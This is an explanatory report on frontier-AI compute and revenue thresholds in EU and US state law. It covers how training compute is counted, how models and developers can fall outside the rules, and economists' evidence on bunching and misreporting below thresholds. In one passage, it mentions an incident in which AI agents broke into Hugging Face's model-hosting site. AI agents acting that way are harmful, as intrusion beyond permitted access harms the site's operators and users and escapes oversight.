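# Shadow activity below compute and reporting thresholds for frontier AI

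## Which thresholds apply to frontier AI, and what counts as shadow activity?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build them at great expense, and since 2023 governments have begun to place legal duties on those companies, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Most of these duties apply only above a threshold, most commonly an amount of computation used to train the model. The developer's revenue often serves as a second measure.

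Thresholds spare small firms and university laboratories paperwork, but they also limit what governments know, because developers below the thresholds usually have nothing to file. Shadow activity is AI training or deployment of a kind that regulators want to monitor but that no authority has on record. (In business writing, "shadow AI" instead means employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved.) Shadow activity can be lawful or unlawful. Telling which requires a close reading of the rules, and those rules depend on a way of measuring training runs.

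### Measuring a training run

Compute thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* warns that people often confuse this total with FLOPS, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second, and that even official documents contain the mistake.

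A simple formula gives a good estimate of that total for a language model:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic and adds four more operations.

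Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

According to Digital Magazin, the Austrian regulator RTR gave the same figure for the model. That is almost four times the European Union's upper threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, but California does not count it as a frontier model. Meta would have had to train the same 405 billion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

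The formula leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the active ones. It also does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating answers for grading. Finding N and D is a bigger problem for outsiders. Digital Magazin notes that developers of proprietary models have not officially published their training totals and that the figures in circulation are estimates.

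### The rules in December 2026

The EU applies two compute thresholds under its AI Act. The lower one, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, is set in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rather than in the Act itself. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes the Commission's "indicative criterion" as training compute above 10²³ FLOP together with an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

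The Act itself sets the upper threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes a "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists loss of control, cyber offence and chemical or biological incidents among these harms. The Commission can also place a model in this class on other criteria, so a provider that stays under 10²⁵ FLOP may still face the extra duties. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

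In the United States, the binding rules come from three states that use nearly identical definitions, which California wrote first. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

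Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's original bill was too broad and too vague, and the amendments she later signed brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates a register of large frontier developers, which California lacks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, has a register too. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

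| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who must come forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | Indicatively, more than 10²³ FLOP and an ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No advance notice; the provider supplies documents to authorities on request |
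| EU AI Act, systemic risk (enforceable since August 2026) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision on other criteria | The above, plus risk assessment, adversarial testing, cybersecurity and incident reports | Same | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million of revenue | All: report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large: safety framework, summaries of internal-use risk | $1 million per violation | Nobody has to register |
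| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | Large developers file a disclosure statement every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028) | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | Large developers file a disclosure statement every year |

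Lawyers disagree on how uniform the American rules are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first description better fits the question of who falls below the thresholds, since the compute and revenue figures are identical. The rules do differ in their duties and deadlines.

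In all three states, a company with $500 million or less in revenue that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must still publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. Summaries tend to omit these duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, for instance, describes the New York law as one for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The main penalty clause in each statute mentions only large frontier developers. If a smaller developer fails to report, the attorney general cannot seek the million-dollar penalty, though other laws may still apply.

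The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a disclosure statement to give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact persons. The regulator may ask for more, but the statute does not require a list of models, training runs or computing sites. From their new registers, New York and Illinois will therefore know which companies have declared themselves to be large frontier developers, but they may still know little about what those companies are training. The daily fine for failing to register adds up to $365,000 over a full year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it, though other penalties can also apply.

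Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead uses a classified test of what a model can do. Outsiders cannot tell from public figures which models the test would cover, and because the process is voluntary, a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule.

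### Training, release and internal use

Duties tied to a compute threshold begin at different stages. Some begin at training, others when the developer starts using the model internally, and others at public release. Developers often use a model only internally at first, and some models are never released.

In California, training alone triggers few duties. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that will pass 10²⁶, because the definition includes computing power that it "intends to use". It must then protect whistleblowers and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to announce the run. New York and Illinois require more of large companies, which may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file, so their duty to register can begin long before any release. Notice to the EU may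 also be due early, because a company that has reserved the chips for a run usually knows in advance whether the total will exceed 10²⁵.

The state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, meaning when it makes the model available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a company can give a model to outside testers for months without having to publish a report. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments.

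Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, comes between training and release. The three states cover it only for large frontier developers, whose safety frameworks must address the risks of internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records law, but internal use described in one is not shadow activity, because an authority has a record of it.

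A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ and use it only in-house without having to file regular reports with any of the three states. It would have to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but otherwise the states might never learn that the model exists.

European law is less clear on internal use. A provider's duties generally begin when it places a model on the EU market, and recital 97 of the AI Act exempts a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The recital could therefore be read as either exempting or covering a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that a company uses only internally.

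### Uncovered activity, avoidance and evasion

Three invented companies show the different ways in which activity can end up without a record.

A robotics firm in Texas trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It chose that size because larger models do not fit on its customers' machines. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 6% of the American threshold. The firm sells only in the United States, so it files nothing. This is *uncovered activity*, meaning activity that lawfully falls outside a rule although nobody arranged it to. California's legislature knew that it was leaving such models out. It declared in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

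The second company plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, which would take 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After its lawyers read the state laws, the company cuts the training text to 32 trillion tokens before the run begins. The total drops to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company does not have to report the model. This is *avoidance*, which means lawfully arranging activity so that it stays outside a rule. The model is probably almost as capable as the one originally planned.

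The third company has $2 billion in revenue and serves customers in New York. In 2027 it uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model's original training run and another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Both stages count under the law, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁶. The company leaves out the second stage, concludes that it has no frontier model and does not register. This is *evasion*, an unlawful failure to report or register activity that a rule covers. An honest mistake would still be evasion in this sense. The RAISE Act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements about risk and compliance, but not a missing registration.

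The second and third cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a company splits one large job into several smaller ones so that none crosses a threshold, a practice known as compute structuring. If the law counts each job separately, this is avoidance. If the law adds them up, as the state laws do with a developer's later changes to its own model, leaving some out is evasion. The EU's methods for counting fine-tuning and synthetic data raise similar questions.

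A regulator cannot use filings to tell the three companies apart, because none of them has filed anything. They differ in the size of the run and the reason for it, and both are in the developer's own records. California's lawmakers seem to have recognized the problem of verifying size. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53 and consider whether someone other than the developer could verify which developers they cover.

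## How much frontier AI falls below the thresholds with nothing hidden?

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He said these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some had used far less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Its *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* attributes the same figure to Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. If they are right, California's law did not treat most of the year's Claude models as frontier models, without anyone having to hide anything.

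McCandlish did not name the models, give their training totals or explain how Anthropic had counted, and no outsider has published a check of his claim. He said in a later reply that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It is unclear whether they also include the compute used by other models that wrote training text or served as teachers. Anthropic also has mixed incentives. McCandlish said that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, but the claim also advertises the company's efficiency, which he believes exceeds its rivals'.

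Outsiders can only guess which models exceed the thresholds. Vladimir Nesov thought that Opus 5.5 probably exceeded the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably had not. He had earlier estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models. If his newer guess is right, the earlier estimate was at least three times too high and wrongly placed those models above the threshold.

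The gap in California's coverage is narrower than it first appears. Anthropic sells these models, so the authorities know they exist. The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded 10²⁶, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer. But a frontier developer's duties mostly concern its frontier models. Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report for a smaller model, and it does not have to report an accident with one, because the law defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models. Some of the models that California leaves out are probably above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which would subject them to the EU's heavier duties.

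McCandlish gave the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a site that hosts AI models, as an example of an accident that this approach misses. According to IT之家, the incident fell outside the scope of regulation because of reliance on the compute threshold alone. California was already reconsidering its law. On 18 November its Government Operations Agency released a report prepared with four outside experts. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow" and wider reporting of safety incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours, and that developers would have to disclose how much computing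 they use to automate AI development.

Standards for all AI companies, taken literally, would apply to developers regardless of the size of their training runs. Disclosing the computing used for automation could also reveal work that is not counted in any model's training total. But these are only recommendations, and legislators could not propose bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

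### Why less compute can produce a stronger model

When the EU drafted its AI Act, training compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90 to 99% of that compute, according to a 2025 essay by the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. More compute meant a larger model trained on more text, which was usually a better model. Several developments have since weakened the link between training compute and capability.

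One is better algorithms, which let a developer get the same result with fewer operations. Researchers often describe the effect with a multiplier:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

A developer that doubles its efficiency can halve its training compute without losing performance. The legal thresholds are based only on training compute, so developers can build more capable models without getting closer to them.

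Estimates of how fast efficiency improves are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Epoch AI, analysed more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). At the central rate, if a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, another developer could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 months, or in 8 to 22 months across the confidence interval. The study measured how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds, and its data end well before the models that McCandlish described.

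Progress appears to have sped up since then. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

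A lower loss can come from more compute or better data as well as from better algorithms, so the curve alone does not show how much efficiency has improved. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits it has little test data. McCandlish's statement, if accurate, is more direct evidence because it concerns frontier models with known upper limits on their compute. He credits algorithms with much of the recent improvement. He also expects progress to accelerate as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs grow little.

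More efficient training could also undermine proposals for an international slowdown, which often rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN worried that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods introduced in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5.0 would then still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. His numbers are guesses, but if they are right, a threefold efficiency gain is enough to bring a model of that class down to the American threshold.

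Reinforcement learning after pre-training also raises capability, often with relatively little compute. The developer gives the model problems, scores its answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this stage leaves the pre-training loss unchanged. According to IT之家, he illustrated the effect with OpenAI's models and a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

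Kaplan's figures do not show how much compute the extra training used, but Epoch AI has estimated it for two models. The reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Scores on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1, though part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer, and Epoch AI was not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides a cleaner comparison because the same model was tested early and late in its reinforcement learning. Its score on a mathematics competition test rose from 10% to 71%, with training that Epoch AI estimates used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

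The law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but this stage makes a model stronger for a given total. If developers keep expanding it, it could instead push models over the thresholds. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace, many models would soon cross the thresholds, though McCandlish's figures, which include reinforcement learning, suggest that most Claude models had not yet done so.

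In distillation, much of the computation behind the finished model takes place in another model. A large "teacher" processes text, and a smaller "student" learns to imitate its outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and distilling it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, according to Epoch AI. Meta used the same method to train its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Developers have a commercial reason to distil, since small models are faster and cheaper to run. Nesov speculated that Anthropic might have made Opus 4.8 partly in this way, with Mythos 5 as the teacher. If so, a compute total for Opus 4.8 alone would leave out the teacher's compute, which was important to making Opus 4.8 so capable.

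Some capability comes only after training. A model can give better answers if it works on a hard question for longer, searches the web or runs code, even though its parameters stay the same. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, turns a general Claude model into a much better programming assistant by giving it access to tools. None of this adds to training compute, and two companies that use the same model can end up with systems of very different strength.

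Epoch AI thinks compute thresholds may still be useful. Developers plan most of a model's training compute before they start, auditors can check it afterwards, and the same unit works for every company. Epoch AI also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers who use the most compute. A threshold could therefore help regulators choose which models to examine, even if it predicts poorly what those models can do.

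### What the law counts and what it leaves out

The three American states count the compute a developer uses for later changes to its model as well as for the original run, but their definitions do not mention compute used to generate text with other models or to train a teacher model. A developer could argue that generating training text is separate from training, and a regulator could argue that it should count because the text has no other purpose.

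The EU's count is broader. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes computation for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data are text or other training examples produced by a model, and generating them can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. The recital mentions generating the data but not training the model that generates them.

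Developers also use models to filter training text, build practice tasks and grade answers during reinforcement learning. A model that grades answers is called a reward model, and a developer may have to generate millions of answers to train one. OpenAI researchers credited reward models with part of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Epoch AI, current rules don't account for the compute behind reward models at all. The EU's wording seems broad enough to include that compute, but a provider could read the recital more narrowly.

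These differences also affect outside estimates. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include pre-training and post-training but not the compute used for generating synthetic data. Its figure for a model can therefore be lower than the total counted under EU law, even if every number behind it is correct.

California and the European Commission take different approaches to companies that build on another company's model. California's definition refers to the computing power that the developer uses, which suggests that a company fine-tuning someone else's model counts only its own share. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

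Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to retrain it, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and still not count as a provider under this test. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original total, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Secrecy about the original model can therefore make the rule stricter for those who build on it. If the original took 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier that knew the total could use ten times as much compute before becoming a provider as one that could not find out or estimate it.

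The one-third rule has the same weakness as the thresholds, because it measures the compute used rather than the capability gained. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning of R1-Zero took only a fifth of the pre-training compute. If another company had done the same work on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed under the one-third line while raising the mathematics score from 10% to 71%.

### A worked example

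A hypothetical company wants a strong model that is cheap to run. It first trains a teacher model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens and never releases it. The teacher then generates 15 trillion tokens of training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one, because generation doesn't update the parameters. The company trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on this text and another 45 trillion tokens, then finishes with reinforcement learning that takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

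| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Student's total in California | Student's total in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Generating text | 2 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Pre-training the student | 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Assumed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Counted | Counted |
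| **Total** | | **11.4 × 10²⁵** | **5.1 × 10²⁵** | **6.0 × 10²⁵** |

The student's full lineage took 1.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold, but California's definition clearly covers only about half of that. The teacher is also below the threshold. The company therefore has no frontier model under California's definition, although it used more than 10²⁶ operations to produce one product. If it chose this method to save running costs, this is uncovered activity. In the EU, the same student would be well above the 10²⁵ threshold by either total, so its provider would have to notify the Commission.

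California could close this gap by counting the training compute of a model's whole lineage, but that would create another problem. Suppose the company makes five students of this size, each trained on its own batch of text from the one teacher. If the teacher's full training compute counts toward every student, each has a total of 1.14 × 10²⁶ and all five are frontier models, even though the company trained the teacher only once. If that compute is divided equally among the students, a model's legal status depends on how many other students the company makes, and with five, each has about 7.1 × 10²⁵ and none is a frontier model.

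### How a fixed threshold also catches ordinary models

The errors discussed so far are omissions, but a threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP (both ranges are 90% confidence intervals). The forecast is based on projections of total training compute and how developers will divide it among their models. It also predicts that the number of new models above each threshold will rise from year to year.

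Most of the more than one hundred models expected to be above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 will probably be well behind the best models of the day, and some will be several years old. Their providers would still face the EU's duties for systemic risk unless the Commission changed the threshold or accepted that a particular model did not belong in the systemic-risk class.

This forecast is compatible with McCandlish's disclosure, since training budgets can grow while some developers learn to achieve more with less compute. But the disclosure is a reason for caution about the forecast's numbers, because forecasts based on past models depend partly on outside estimates of the compute used to train them. If those estimates are too high for other companies too, as Nesov's apparently was for Opus, fewer models will cross the thresholds than Kumar and Manning expect. Counting the compute used to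 generate synthetic data, as the EU does, would raise the number.

A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 could be ordinary for its time but still match or exceed the frontier models of August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every 8 months, it would fall by a factor of about 90 in the 52 months from August 2024 to December 2028. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of that period would then match one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, far more than any training run known at that time. This factor is very uncertain, because halving times of 14 and 5 months give factors of about 13 and 1,350. Even with a factor of 13, the model would have been at or beyond the frontier in August 2024.

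A threshold meant to cover every model capable of a certain harm should therefore fall as algorithms improve, and will cover many models, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced models should rise as training runs grow. The AI Act is closer to the second aim, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. But it presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training compute exceeds a fixed amount. Most of the models in Kumar and Manning's forecast would probably not meet the definition in 2028, but their providers would still have to notify the Commission and then argue that the presumption was wrong.

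## Do thresholds give developers a reason to shrink or hide their activity?

A developer that plans a training run above a threshold can comply with the rule, keep the run below the line, or carry it out in secret. Each choice has a cost, and a developer that thinks only about money will pick the cheapest:

- Complying costs K.
- Staying below the line costs L.
- Concealing costs H + p × F.

K is the cost of complying with the rule. L is the profit lost because the model is weaker, or because reaching the same quality with less compute takes extra research. H is the cost of concealment, such as keeping false records and paying staff to stay silent. The last term is the chance of detection, p, multiplied by the penalty, F.

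### Two rules at the same line

Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a rule applies from 10²⁶ FLOP. (All the dollar amounts here are invented.) Cutting the run to just under the threshold would make the model slightly worse and lose the company $40 million in profit. Hiding the run would cost $3 million, plus a 30% chance of being detected and paying a $1 million penalty, for an average total of $3.3 million.

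The company can comply with a disclosure rule by writing a safety plan and publishing a report, at a cost of $2 million. If the rule instead bans runs above the threshold, the company's only lawful choice is the smaller run.

| Choice | Disclosure duty | Ban on larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and train the full model | $2 million | Not possible |
| Stay below the line | $40 million | $40 million |
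| Conceal | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| **Cheapest** | **Comply** | **Conceal** |

The company's best choice changes from obeying the law to breaking it between the two columns, even though the threshold, the penalty and the chance of detection stay the same. For the ban to deter the company on financial grounds alone, the penalty would have to exceed ($40 million − $3 million) / 0.3, or about $123 million. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum for general-purpose models, would exceed that only for a company with turnover above about $4.1 billion.

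The incentive to shrink a run also depends on how far the planned run is above the threshold. If the company had planned a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, cutting it to the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold might cost $2 billion. The company would still comply with a disclosure duty, since filing costs only $2 million, but the penalty needed to enforce a ban would rise to almost $6.7 billion. If it had planned a run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it could cut the run by 1% for perhaps $500,000. That is less than the cost of filing, so even a mild disclosure duty would give the company a reason to shrink the run.

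The $1 million penalty contributes little to these results. If concealment cost $500,000 instead of $3 million, hiding the original run would cost $800,000 on average, which would be cheaper than complying even under the disclosure duty. A large developer probably complies with such a rule because it would struggle to keep hundreds of employees quiet, and its reputation would suffer if one of them talked.

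A rule that requires permission falls between disclosure and a ban. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers get a regulator's authorization before starting any run above a large compute threshold. They would have to submit details of the model, a timetable, forecasts of the model's capabilities and proof of their security measures. If the paperwork and delay cost the example company $10 million and the regulator turned down one application in four, complying would cost $20 million on average, about six times as much as concealment. The first challenge the paper lists is developers deploying a model without approval, for example internally.

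In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider compute relatively hard to game. A developer that cuts compute generally gets a less capable and therefore less risky model, so staying below the threshold partly achieves what the regulator wanted. This argument is good for large cuts but applies much less to a run that needs to shrink by only a few percent. They also note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, which leaves a developer near the threshold some room to choose a method that gives a lower count. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much. Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share, so such a rule would let developers move work into a stage that it doesn't count.

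### How economists measure bunching

If a threshold changes behaviour, unusually many cases should fall just on its favourable side and unusually few just on the other. Economists call the excess "bunching". It is strongest at a "notch", where crossing the line even slightly brings on the whole burden. Compute thresholds are notches because exceeding one by a single operation makes a model a frontier model.

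Pakistan's income tax had many notches, where a small raise could leave someone worse off because each bracket's rate applied to their entire income. For example, a person who earns 500,000 rupees and pays 5% would owe an extra 5,000 rupees on crossing into a 6% bracket, and would have to earn about 5,300 more to return to the same after-tax income. Nobody who understood the schedule would choose to earn between 500,000 and 505,300 rupees.

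Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, had the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. They sorted the taxpayers into bins 100 rupees wide and counted each bin. They then set aside the bins near a notch, fitted a smooth curve to the rest, and used it to predict how many people the missing bins would have held without the notch. The bunching is the sum of the differences below the line:

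excess = Σ (observed count − predicted count)

The same subtraction above the line gives the number of people missing there. People with poor records often report round incomes such as 300,000 rupees, and tax brackets also tend to begin at round numbers, which complicates the calculation. Kleven and Waseem therefore measured how much people clustered at similar round numbers that had no notch, and allowed for that in the prediction.

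The study found that self-employed people bunched sharply below every notch and that wage earners bunched less. When a 2008 reform removed notches for wage earners, the bunching at those notches disappeared, which is strong evidence that the notches had caused it. But among people who would have gained by earning less, about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed did not react, apparently in many cases because they did not understand the tax schedule.

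Frontier developers have lawyers, plan their runs months ahead and can calculate their own compute totals, so they should be less limited by ignorance than Pakistani wage earners were. If crossing a compute threshold were expensive, they would probably respond more sharply.

### French firms at 50 employees

France is a closer comparison because its thresholds apply to companies and impose duties rather than taxes. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and meet several other obligations.

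Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records covering French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates come from manufacturing, with about 200,000 active firms. Without a threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. Instead, firms bunched just below 50 employees, their numbers dipped until about 59, and above that there were fewer firms than the pattern among smaller ones predicted. Firms also seemed to stop growing just below 50, since 12% stayed at exactly 49 employees for two consecutive years, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

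Their model assumes that better managers run larger firms. A manager whose firm would naturally have 52 employees loses little by stopping at 49, but one who could run a firm of 500 would lose far too much, so only firms that would otherwise be just above the threshold stay below it. They estimated from the shape of the firm-size distribution that the rules cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main scenario, where wages cannot fall far enough to absorb the cost, this lowers welfare by about 3.4% of GDP. The loss would be 1.3% if wages were fully flexible.

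Those estimates rely mainly on the number of employees each firm reported on its tax return. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted the workers using the social security records that employers must file for each person on the payroll. The spike at 49 disappeared in the new count, because many of the firms had grown past the threshold but reported that they were still below it.

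The pattern of errors suggests that the underreporting was deliberate. The share of firms reporting too few workers rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that each declared 49. Careless record-keeping would not produce this pattern. Underreporting also seems to have helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passed 49, but there was no such jump when the recalculated workforce did.

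France's enforcement of the rules made misreporting easy. Calculating firm size under the labour code required details of every contract, and employers did not have to file the result. A union that wanted to organize a firm could usually see only the public headcount from its tax return. A wrong headcount there did not change the firm's tax and carried practically no penalty, whereas errors in the payroll records could lead to heavy fines. In the cost comparison, H and p × F were both close to zero for the tax return, so firms misreported their headcount there.

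Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much, because employers who lie to the authorities risk fines and prison. They also found a fainter jump in the payroll data but similar cost estimates, which they attributed to the lower number of large firms rather than to the spike. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, reply that many firms never bore the cost because they did not comply, and that the threshold may have had only limited effects on growth. Their evidence about the spike is hard to dismiss. The economic cost is less settled, though an estimate that assumes full compliance is probably too high.

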